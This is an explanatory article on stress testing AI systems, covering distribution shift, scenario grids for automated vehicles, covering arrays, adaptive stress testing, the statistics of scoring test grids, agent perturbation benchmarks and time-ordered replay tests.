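# Stress testing AI systems across scenarios and over years

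## Testing at one point and testing across conditions and years

Stress testing an AI system means running it under deliberately harsh or different conditions to find where and how it fails. It matters most for systems that stay in use long after their makers have tested them, such as a model that screens loan applications, a classifier that reads medical images, or a robot or software agent that takes a series of actions. Developers usually test such a system once, on data much like the data they built it from, and report one score. A tester can also vary the conditions of use systematically (another economy, another hospital, another mix of customers), or follow the system through months or years, recorded or simulated, to see whether its performance holds.

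### The held-out test

The routine test works like this. A developer collects examples with known answers, say past loans and whether each borrower repaid, and sets a share of them aside at random. The developer fits the model to the rest, then counts how often it gets the held-out share right. Chance alone decided which examples went where, so the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, and the model has never seen them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such scores can support, lists the conditions behind the inference: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, the samples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. (A distribution is the pattern of how often each combination of inputs and outcomes turns up.)

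*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) adopts the term "contract" for the kind of guarantee a held-out test gives the developer about average performance on future data from the same distribution. With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy of 90 percent has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, and with 100,000 cases the error shrinks to a fifth of a point. But adding cases from the same source makes the estimate more precise only for data from that source.

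The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from healthy men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the startup used blood from university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Its accuracy would also have been nearly perfect on held-out samples from the same two groups.

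A point evaluation tests a system under one set of conditions, at one time, and gives one score. Even when the training data suit the job, it can miss differences in how models behave under other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting values. The held-out scores were practically equal, but the models behaved differently from one another on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The held-out scores could not have been used to pick the better models.

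### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions that developers built a system on and those it encounters in use. The joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y can be factored in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the contrast and brightness are outside the range of the model's training images.

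In a label shift, the outcome rates, P(Y), change, while the way each outcome looks, P(X | Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the standard example, flu. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of people with flu cough and 10 percent of everyone else does. If 1 percent of patients have flu, a coughing patient has about a 7 percent chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with flu to 10 percent, that chance rises to about 47 percent. A model with the old rate built in will miss many cases, even though the disease itself has not changed.

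In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Some definitions also require the distribution of inputs, P(X), to stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, drops that requirement, which seems right for real cases. A recession, for example, changes both who applies for a loan and what an applicant's income predicts.

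No method can handle every shift in the data. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which all the "cat" and "dog" labels swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nothing in the pictures can reveal the change. A tester therefore has to state which change a test imposes, and the result applies to that change.

### Systems that act

An agent produces its own data by interacting with an environment, and more parts of that process can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward.) The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o, an action a follows, the environment moves to a new state s′, and a reward r comes back:

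p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor on the right can shift separately. Wibowo and colleagues tried this on a 30-by-30 grid where an agent has to reach a target past ten obstacles, changing one factor at a time after 250 episodes of learning. For the starting state, they moved the agent's start from the bottom side to the right side. For the dynamics, they made the previously still obstacles move one cell per step. For the reward, they cut both the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for a collision from 10 to 1, and multiplied the penalty for each move by 1,000. For the observation, they shifted the agent's view by one cell along both axes. For the last factor, policy implementation (the mechanism that turns a learned policy into actions), they rounded the numbers used to choose each action more coarsely.

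Three standard learning algorithms reacted quite differently. Of the changes tested, moving obstacles were the one DQN recovered from best and the one that hurt PPO most. This is a toy world with five runs per condition, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But a published benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse also suggests that robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. PPO had learned to control a simulated running robot without noise, and the testers then added random noise. Noise on the observations cut the robot's total reward by 84 percent, while noise with the same standard deviation on the actions cut it by 34 percent. Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal noise need not be an equally strong disturbance in both places. Still, calling an agent "robust" means little without stating what it is robust to.

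The taxonomy also separates what changes from when it changes, which can be between training and use, during use, or both. A shift occurs when the rules of the environment change, not merely when time passes. Obstacles that move under a fixed rule create a new situation at every step, but this isn't a shift because the agent can learn the rule.

### Where the stress test comes from

Stress testing began in engineering. Engineers test aeroplanes, ships and power grids under plausible extremes during design and construction. *Stress Testing*, a chapter in a book on bank risk, reports that one such test showed the Citibank tower in Manhattan to be vulnerable to severe hurricane damage, in time for repairs. Semiconductor makers run their devices at raised voltage and temperature for tens to hundreds of hours so that the weak ones fail at the factory. IEEE's *Stress Test* describes this procedure,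 which the industry calls burn-in.

Bank stress tests are based on an imagined course of events. They became prominent after the 2008 financial crisis, though academics and supervisors had discussed the idea earlier (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016, *Stress testing of banks*). In February 2009 American supervisors asked the 19 largest banks to project their losses and revenues over two years under two scenarios, with different assumptions about economic growth, unemployment and house prices. The milder scenario followed the consensus of forecasters. The supervisors designed the other to be severe but plausible, with a roughly 10 to 15 percent chance that each variable would turn out even worse. In *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Tarullo (2010) reported that ten of the 19 banks needed another $75 billion in capital under the severe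 scenario. He concluded that "we must test to the tail, not to the mode". A severe scenario is neither a forecast nor a worst case, and in 2009 growth and unemployment were worse than the supervisors had assumed in theirs, while house prices fell less.

In machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues described three forms of stress test: comparing scores across subgroups, scoring the model on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, and altering single inputs to see whether the output changes when it should not. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, still lists the same three. All of them compare conditions, but unlike bank stress tests, none requires a horizon, the length of time over which the tester follows the system.

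### Benchmarks, attacks and monitoring

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a common score, used mainly to rank systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites substantial evidence that scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rank models robustly over a broad class of image problems. But rankings don't always carry over. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper on agents, cites a rank correlation of −0.13 between public and private results in one track of a benchmark, so the public ranking did not predict the private one. A benchmark can also contain a stress test. *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count fish in sonar recordings, keeps whole rivers out of training and scores the programs on those, because people who install such a program at a new river need to know how well it works on rivers it wasn't trained on.

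In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a person or program searches for inputs that break a particular system and adapts the search as the system responds. A stress test instead takes its conditions from the outside world, such as a recession. Neither yields a fair sample of ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists representative inputs among the requirements for any inference from a test to deployment, and a stress test deliberately does without them. Its score therefore supports a claim about roughly how the system will perform if the tested conditions arise, but not an estimate of average performance in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to automated driving, where the roads, weather and traffic of the test are part of the claim and any wider conclusion needs more evidence.

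Monitoring tracks a system after release, under real conditions that no test can match, but it covers only what has already happened. It can also be slow. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that detecting a label shift requires true outcomes from before and after release, though some estimators do without the later ones by making further assumptions. A lender may wait years for those outcomes. Monitoring the inputs alone can miss a change. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which an agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30 percent of the time and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" 70 percent of the time.

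### Looking past the average

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, a short paper from Google, that testers can learn too little even when they score a system on a shifted dataset. Testing on a new distribution replaces one average with another, and an average weights every example, context and error alike. A score for detecting stop signs ignores whether a cyclist is in the picture. In a self-driving car's score, misreading a can on the street counts the same as misreading a pedestrian. A system with 99 percent accuracy may still have a severe weakness in the remaining 1 percent. They recommend three long-standing practices from software engineering: writing tests for specific corner cases, assigning each a severity, and testing the model together with the components around it.

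The paper offers no experiment to support its advice. A tester who follows the advice and drops the average also loses any simple estimate of how often the system will fail, because a list of corner cases doesn't include their frequencies. The tester can avoid this by reporting both the average and the separate results behind it.

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which loan applicants will repay, and tests it under different conditions and in different years. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, using invented figures. Each row is a scenario, meaning a specified set of conditions of use, and each cell is one scenario in one year.

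| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady economy | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Recession | 88 | 80 | 65 |
| New customer mix | 87 | 86 | 86 |

The usual test covers the top left cell, where the score is 90. The mean across all nine cells is 84.6, and the worst score is 65.

Suppose the bank widens its test in only one direction. If it runs all three scenarios for one year, it gets 90, 88 and 87, and the recession looks like less of a problem than the new customers. If it tests only a steady economy for three years, it gets 90, 90 and 89. It would probably release the model in either case. Scenario and horizon are separate dimensions, and this failure appears only when the bank extends both.

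The recession lowers the model's score by two points in year 1, and waiting until year 3 in a steady economy lowers it by one. If the two effects added up, the model would score 87 in the third year of a recession. It scores 65, so the other 22 points come from the combination. The effects do add up for the new customer mix, where 87 less one is 86. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes the difficulty of dividing up such a loss in general terms. It splits the gap between benchmark and deployment into contributions from each assumption that fails, and cautions that the split depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. Here the recession accounts for two points if the bank considers it first and 24 if it considers the passage of time first.

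A plausible explanation for the numbers is that the model learned, in good years, to predict repayment from steady employment. Early in the recession, borrowers who lose their jobs keep paying from their savings. By the third year the savings are gone, more borrowers default (a label shift), and a good employment record predicts repayment less well than it did (a concept shift). The 65 percent accuracy may even overstate how useful the model is. If 30 percent of applicants default that year, a bank that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 70 percent of the time.

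How long the bank keeps watching also matters. If it had stopped after the second year of the recession and extended a straight line through 88 and 80, it would have expected 72.

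## Scenario grids

The bank in the example picked its three scenarios by hand. A scenario grid makes the selection systematic. The tester states the conditions in which people will use the system, chooses factors that vary within those conditions, such as weather or unemployment, and gives each factor a few levels. Each combination of levels is a cell in the grid. The tester then runs the system in the cells and scores the results. Engineers who test automated vehicles have worked out these steps in unusual detail.

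### From intended use to test case

Scenario grids begin with the operational design domain, or ODD. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines the ODD as the conditions a driving system is designed for, including limits on weather, place and time of day. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) also lists road types and traffic density, and describes the ODD as a filter for choosing which scenarios to test. The grid for a shuttle that runs only on city streets needs no motorway scenarios, but it does need rain if the makers allow the shuttle to run in it.

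To find the factors, a manufacturer can follow the regulation's annex and list the objects in the ODD and what each can do. In ordinary, or "nominal", scenarios, another vehicle might brake, turn or cut in, a pedestrian might cross inside or outside a crosswalk, or debris might lie in the lane. Critical scenarios add conditions such as heavy rain or low sun shining into the cameras. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle or the driving system breaks down.

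Testers then specify each scenario at three levels of detail, as set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a speed difference of 10 to 60 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, such as 40 km/h and 20 metres. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and it becomes a test case once the tester adds the vehicle's expected behaviour.

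A continuous range contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so the tester has to divide it into levels. A vehicle that passes at 20, 40 and 60 km/h might still fail near 50. Under the regulation, manufacturers should support their choice of values with evidence such as accident data, and include foreseeable values that no database contains yet. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the reverse process, in which engineers can pick out concrete scenarios from recorded data and assign each to the logical scenario whose ranges it fits. Counting those matches gives a rough idea of how often each kind of situation occurs.

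For a car that cuts in, the regulation also sets the pass mark. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed difference) is at least

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the speed difference, β the strongest braking, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. With belted passengers, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up. At a speed difference of 40 km/h this gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 13 metres. If passengers are standing, the vehicle can brake at only 2.4 m/s², and the figures rise to 2.47 seconds and 27 metres. The regulation tabulates six speed differences for both kinds of vehicle, which makes a small grid of 12 cells, each with its own pass mark. (These figures come from the 2022 text, which the EU has since amended.)

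Much of the format for describing driving scenarios is now standardized. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) cites ISO 34501, a 2022 standard for the vocabulary of driving scenarios, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for specifying an operational design domain (ODD). There is less agreement on how many scenarios a regulator should prescribe. DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, describes a core of about ten "essential" scenarios that every system would have to go through, most of them specified with concrete values.

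The newest international rules prescribe less. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems are safe through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. That leaves the manufacturer to choose most of the grid. Each country also decides how much of the global regulation to adopt, as the American road safety agency NHTSA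 explains in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Covering pairs instead of every cell

A grid of five factors with four levels each has 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. At 50 trials per cell, the tester needs 51,200 runs, and a sixth factor with four levels would multiply that by four. Few testers can complete that many runs outside a fast simulator, so they usually test a selection of the cells.

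An orthogonal array is a selection in which every pair of levels appears equally often. Suppose there are only three factors with two levels each. The full grid has eight cells, but these four runs contain every pair exactly once:

| Run | Light | Road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Light |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Heavy |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Heavy |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Light |

Run 4 will reveal a failure on wet roads at night. But no run combines night, a wet road and heavy traffic, so a vehicle that fails only when all three coincide will pass every run.

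According to *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019), such an array needs λ × v^t runs if each factor has v levels and every combination of t levels appears λ times. With four levels per factor and each pair of levels appearing once, 4² = 16 runs cover all 160 pairs in the five-factor grid. That is less than 2 percent of the runs needed to test every cell. But the grid also has 640 triples, and the 16 runs contain only 160 of them. If a failure needs one particular triple, the array has a three in four chance of missing it. Covering every triple takes at least 64 runs.

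A covering array relaxes the rule so that each combination appears at least once, which makes it easier to handle factors with different numbers of levels. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) mentions an online database of these arrays kept by NIST, the American standards institute, so testers rarely have to construct one themselves.

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many factors a typical failure needs. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software in which testing all pairs would have found 70 percent of the faults, testing all triples would have found 90 percent, and testing all combinations of six would have found every fault in the systems examined. These figures come from conventional software, where a bug is usually in particular lines of code and appears every time its conditions are met.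 A learned model has no such lines, and it may fail in a cell only some of the time, so a single successful run is weak evidence. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised the use of coverage measures on deep learning. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding random tests to a covering array, since these may reveal failures that need more factors.

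A tester who wants to measure the effect of each factor faces a similar limit. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies five choices in the training of small language models, each either on or off. The researchers ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each twice. These runs can separate the effects of single choices and pairs from one another, but they can't separate the effect of each pair from the joint effect of the other three choices. The estimate for a pair is reliable only if that three-way effect is small. If the two effects are large and have opposite signs, they can cancel and make the pair look harmless.

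### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of testing a fixed grid of scenarios. Lee (2018) describes the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. The method looks for the most likely path to a failure, because a collision that ordinary disturbances can cause matters more than one that requires several rare events.

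*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop between a search program and a simulator. The search program chooses a disturbance for the next moment, such as a pedestrian who speeds up or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the vehicle respond, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The search program earns rewards for reaching a failure and for using likely disturbances, and over many attempts it learns which likely sequences lead to failure. It needs no access to the inside of the vehicle's software.

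In symbols, the program looks for the disturbances a₁, a₂, …, a_T that maximise

P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(a_T)

on the condition that the last state is a failure, where each probability may depend on the situation at that moment. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) poses the search as this kind of optimisation problem. Suppose one collision requires a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three small errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three small errors have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000, so they are ten times as likely to cause a collision as the single large one. A grid with one constant sensor error per run would not include that sequence.

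*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that when the search program is rewarded for choosing likely disturbances, it can learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. Testers often add a hint to prevent this, such as a reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an algorithm designed for problems where rewards are rare. It found collisions at a pedestrian crossing without the hint, in cases that other learning methods could not solve.

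The failures may also be uninteresting. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to produce collisions no driver could have avoided, and to rediscover the same few types. Building knowledge about driving into the search produced a wider range of failures.

Lee's version for comparing two systems may be the most useful in routine work. It searches for situations where one system fails and the other does not, so a developer can check whether an update has introduced a weakness. None of these searches gives a success rate for rain or for night driving, and a search that finds no failures may have been a poor one. The likelihoods also depend on the simulator, whose disturbances may not resemble real ones.

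### Reducing the grid to one score

A thousand cell scores are hard to act on, so testers summarize them, and their choice of summary rule can change which system looks better. Suppose system A succeeds 95 percent of the time in 900 cells, 80 percent in another 100, and 40 percent in the remaining 24. System B succeeds 91 percent of the time in each of the 1,024 cells. In actual use, 5 percent of cases fall in the group of 100 cells and 0.1 percent in the 24 where A does worst.

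| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | 92.2 | 91 |
| Worst cell | 40 | 91 |
| Mean of the worst 5 percent of cells | 61.2 | 91 |
| Mean weighted by expected use | 94.2 | 91 |

The plain mean counts every cell equally, so it depends on how the tester divided each factor into levels. Splitting "night" into dusk, moonlight and full darkness would triple the number of dark cells and give them more influence on the score. Weighting cells by expected use removes this problem and estimates average performance in service, provided the tester knows how often each condition occurs. But rare conditions then have little effect on the score. The 24 cells where system A usually fails lower its weighted score by less than a tenth of a point.

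The worst cell is the natural choice when a weakness in any condition would be unacceptable, but a single unlucky result can determine it. The mean of the worst few percent of cells, which banks call expected shortfall when they apply it to losses, is steadier and still exposes system A's weakness. However, someone has to decide what percentage to include.

The EU regulation requires a vehicle to avoid the collision in every cell of the cut-in table. A footnote also suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for the system as a whole, which weights each situation by how often it occurs. Using both standards seems wise, since a vehicle could meet either one and fail the other.

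### Chance and false alarms

Each cell's score is an estimate. If a system succeeds with probability p and the tester runs n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 90 percent and 50 trials, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. Two such cells with the same true success rate can easily score six points apart.

When a grid has many cells, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a system's true success rate is 90 percent in all 1,024 cells, and the tester checks each cell with a test that has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The tester will flag about 51 cells (0.05 × 1,024), all of them false alarms. The worst cell will typically show a success rate of about 74 percent, even though its true rate is 90 percent.

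A standard correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of cells, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. But it also makes real increases in the failure rate hard to detect. At a normal failure rate of 10 percent, a tester would expect 5 failures in 50 trials, but could flag a cell only if it had at least 16. If a cell's true failure rate doubled to 20 percent, it would reach 16 failures only about 3 percent of the time.

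A better approach is to treat the flags as provisional and retest those cells with fresh trials. For 51 cells that takes 2,550 more trials, about 5 percent of the original number, and on average two or three false alarms will remain. The tester can also pool cells. Each level of a factor appears in 256 of the 1,024 cells, so its average uses 12,800 trials and has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Even in the 16-run array, each level appears four times, which gives 200 trials and a standard error of about 2 points. A grid can therefore measure the average effect of rain quite precisely but provide little information about rain at night in heavy traffic.

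Published grids often have too few runs per cell to compare one cell with another. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts language models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. It specifies 192 combinations of 8 models, 3 languages, 4 prompt conditions and 2 role configurations, with 20 repeats of each, for a total of 3,840 runs. A success rate of 90 percent estimated from 20 repeats would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

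In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents on tasks such as booking travel, with three levels of rewording in the instructions and two levels of faults in the agents' tools. For one of his two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9 percent with the original instructions to 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording. He also reduced the grid to a single number, the "surface volume", which was 0.900 for a simple agent design and 0.875 for one that reviews its own mistakes. He concluded that the simpler design is more robust, but each design had only 240 runs, so the gap of 0.025 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03.

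### A reference level for each cell

Even a precise score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested machine learning models that protect power lines by detecting and locating short circuits and other faults. The data came from simulations of four electricity networks. The researchers trained models on varied conditions in a network, then tested them on held-out cases from those conditions and on a separate set of shifted conditions.

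In one task, the model estimates how far along the line a fault lies. On a network called Double Line, with measurements from both ends of the line, its raw average error was 16.1 percent of the line's length under the training conditions and 5.2 percent, about a third as much, under the shifted conditions.

Oelhaf and colleagues don't interpret this as robustness. The shifted test kept the network in one operating state and placed faults at only five positions, whereas the operating state varied in the training data. The test posed a different and probably easier problem, so a lower error on it can't show that the model withstands change.

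They therefore compare the error in each cell with the error from always guessing the average fault position in the training data. For the shifted test on Double Line, that guess is off by about 31 percent of the line, so the model's 5.2 percent error reflects real skill. On the medium-voltage network, with measurements from only one end of the line, the model had little skill even before the shift. Its error rose from 23.9 to 30.5 percent, and both figures are close to the error from the constant guess.

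The constant guess only provides a baseline for poor performance. It would also help to know how well a model trained specifically for the shifted conditions could do. If such a model had an error of 1 percent, an error of 5.2 percent would be disappointing, even though it is well below 16.1 percent.

Some fault-detection models failed under the same shifted conditions. Oelhaf and colleagues score these models by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and healthy periods, so guessing gives 0.5. On Double Line, with measurements from one end, the detector they had selected fell to 0.499. It reported a fault almost all the time, so it missed almost no faults but raised a false alarm in nearly every healthy period. A conventional rule that signals a fault when the current exceeds a fixed threshold scored 0.916. An average over both tasks would have hidden this failure,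 and the benchmark deliberately defines no overall score.

The shift changed several things at once, including the operating state and the way faults varied, so we can't tell from the results which change caused the collapse. Finding out would take a grid that varies those factors separately.

### Grids for language models

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a well-known grid for testing image classifiers. They altered the photographs in ImageNet's validation set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, each at five severities, which made 75 cells. They divided each model's error on a corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption, then averaged the results. In 2022 researchers at Stanford released HELM, which scored 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, using up to seven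 measures, including accuracy, robustness and fairness. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on about 18 percent of those scenarios, and HELM raised the figure to 96 percent.

Language models now also work as agents that use tools and follow procedures, so things can go wrong in more places. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests four sources of information that an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. It damages each source in three ways, by removing something the agent needs, adding something irrelevant, or replacing something true with something false, which makes a grid of 12 cells.

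They ran ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications. Each model did every task in its original form and once in each of the 12 cells, for a total of 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark. One language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each changed a single source, kept the goal and left the task solvable. The altered version of one task about a company takeover omits a figure the agent needs for a valuation. The correct answer stays the same, but the agent has to ask the user for the missing figure first.

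Every model did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 percent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4 percent. The original scores did not predict the losses. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64 on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5 percent and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1 percent. A small loss on one benchmark also did not mean a small loss on the other. Kimi-K3 lost the least of any model on APEX-Agents, 2.5 percent, but lost 28.1 percent on Toolathlon.

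The individual cells contain information that the averages for each factor miss. On APEX-Agents, the worst cell was false information in the procedures, though several others came close. A tester who saw only the averages would have expected irrelevant additions to the procedures to be worst, because damage to the procedures hurt most among the sources and irrelevant additions hurt most among the kinds of damage. On Toolathlon, the worst cell was clearly information missing from the user's request.

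Success rates also don't measure how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) an agent uses. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73 percent more tokens on average, but the median barely changed because a few very long runs accounted for the increase. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original, and found that the agent rarely questioned the altered information.

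The finding that all ten models did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks is solid, but the finer rankings are less so. With 25 tasks in a cell, a success rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 had the largest relative loss, 55.6 percent, but its original score of 16 percent corresponds to only four tasks out of 25. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference between an original run and its altered partner to the alteration. But an agent can succeed on one run and fail on another with identical inputs. Repeated runs of the unaltered tasks would show how large a difference chance can produce.

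Each altered run also contains only one kind of damage, so none of the 12 cells tests two kinds together. An agent might handle an outdated procedure by checking it against the user's request, and a vague request by checking the procedure. Neither check would work if the procedure were outdated and the request were vague.

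## Tests on recorded years in time order

Records of past years include changes that nobody would have thought to put in a grid of test conditions. In a replay test, the tester picks a past date, builds the system from what people knew then, and checks how it would have done in the years that followed.

### How a replay test works

Suppose the bank has loan records from 2008 to 2020. The tester sets a cutoff, say the end of 2014, trains the model on what the bank knew by that date, and scores it separately on the applicants of each later year. The yearly scores form a trajectory. A model that declines slowly could have the same average score over those years as one that collapses for a year and recovers.

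The tester also has to decide whether to update the model after the cutoff. A frozen model's scores show how well it performs as its training data gets older. If the model is updated every month or year, using only what the bank knew at the time, its scores measure the model and its maintenance together. A bank that plans to retrain every January should do the same in the test. Testing a frozen model as well shows how much the retraining helps. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, made this comparison with news articles. They trained one language model in January 2012 and never updated it, and updated another every month. On later articles, the frozen model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 30 percent higher than the updated model's.

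The rule about past knowledge applies to a model's inputs and the developer's choices as well as to training examples. If a model uses the unemployment rate, the tester needs the figure as first published, because statistical agencies revise such figures later. Choices based on data from the test period also break the rule, because nobody could have made them before the period began. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against using the test period to choose between saved versions of a model or to set the threshold for an alarm.

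Some testers leave a gap between the training and test periods. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank customers, uses a three-month gap. Without one, a figure such as a customer's average spending over the past quarter could include data from the same weeks in both periods.

Splitting by date doesn't separate the customers, however. In the mortgage data of *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), a cutoff about 80 percent of the way through leaves 75 percent of the loans with records on both sides. A model can then do well partly because it has seen the same loans before. On the mortgage data, this advantage remained even when there was a gap between the two periods. A bank that will go on monitoring the same loans can keep the overlap, but one that wants to know how well the model works on new customers has to test it on customers left out of training, as well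 as on later dates.

### What a random split hides

With a random split, a test case often has close neighbours in the training data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses records taken every second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. If the tester sets aside a random fifth of them, the model has usually seen the ship's state a second or two before and after each test record. The researchers compared six models this way, then retrained them on the earliest 80 percent of the records and tested them on the rest. The two families of models swapped places in the ranking. Models built from many decision trees still fitted their training data well but did much worse on the later records.

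The size of this effect depends on the starting date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. It measures them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here, a click) above a randomly chosen negative one. From one starting date, all three models scored about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the nearest later day. From another, the difference was less than 0.001 for each model. A tester who tries only one starting date may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much time matters.

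### Wild-Time and what followed

Researchers knew that models get worse with age long before they had a common test for it. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the actual number of cases. The paper also cites a study which found that language models got worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written.

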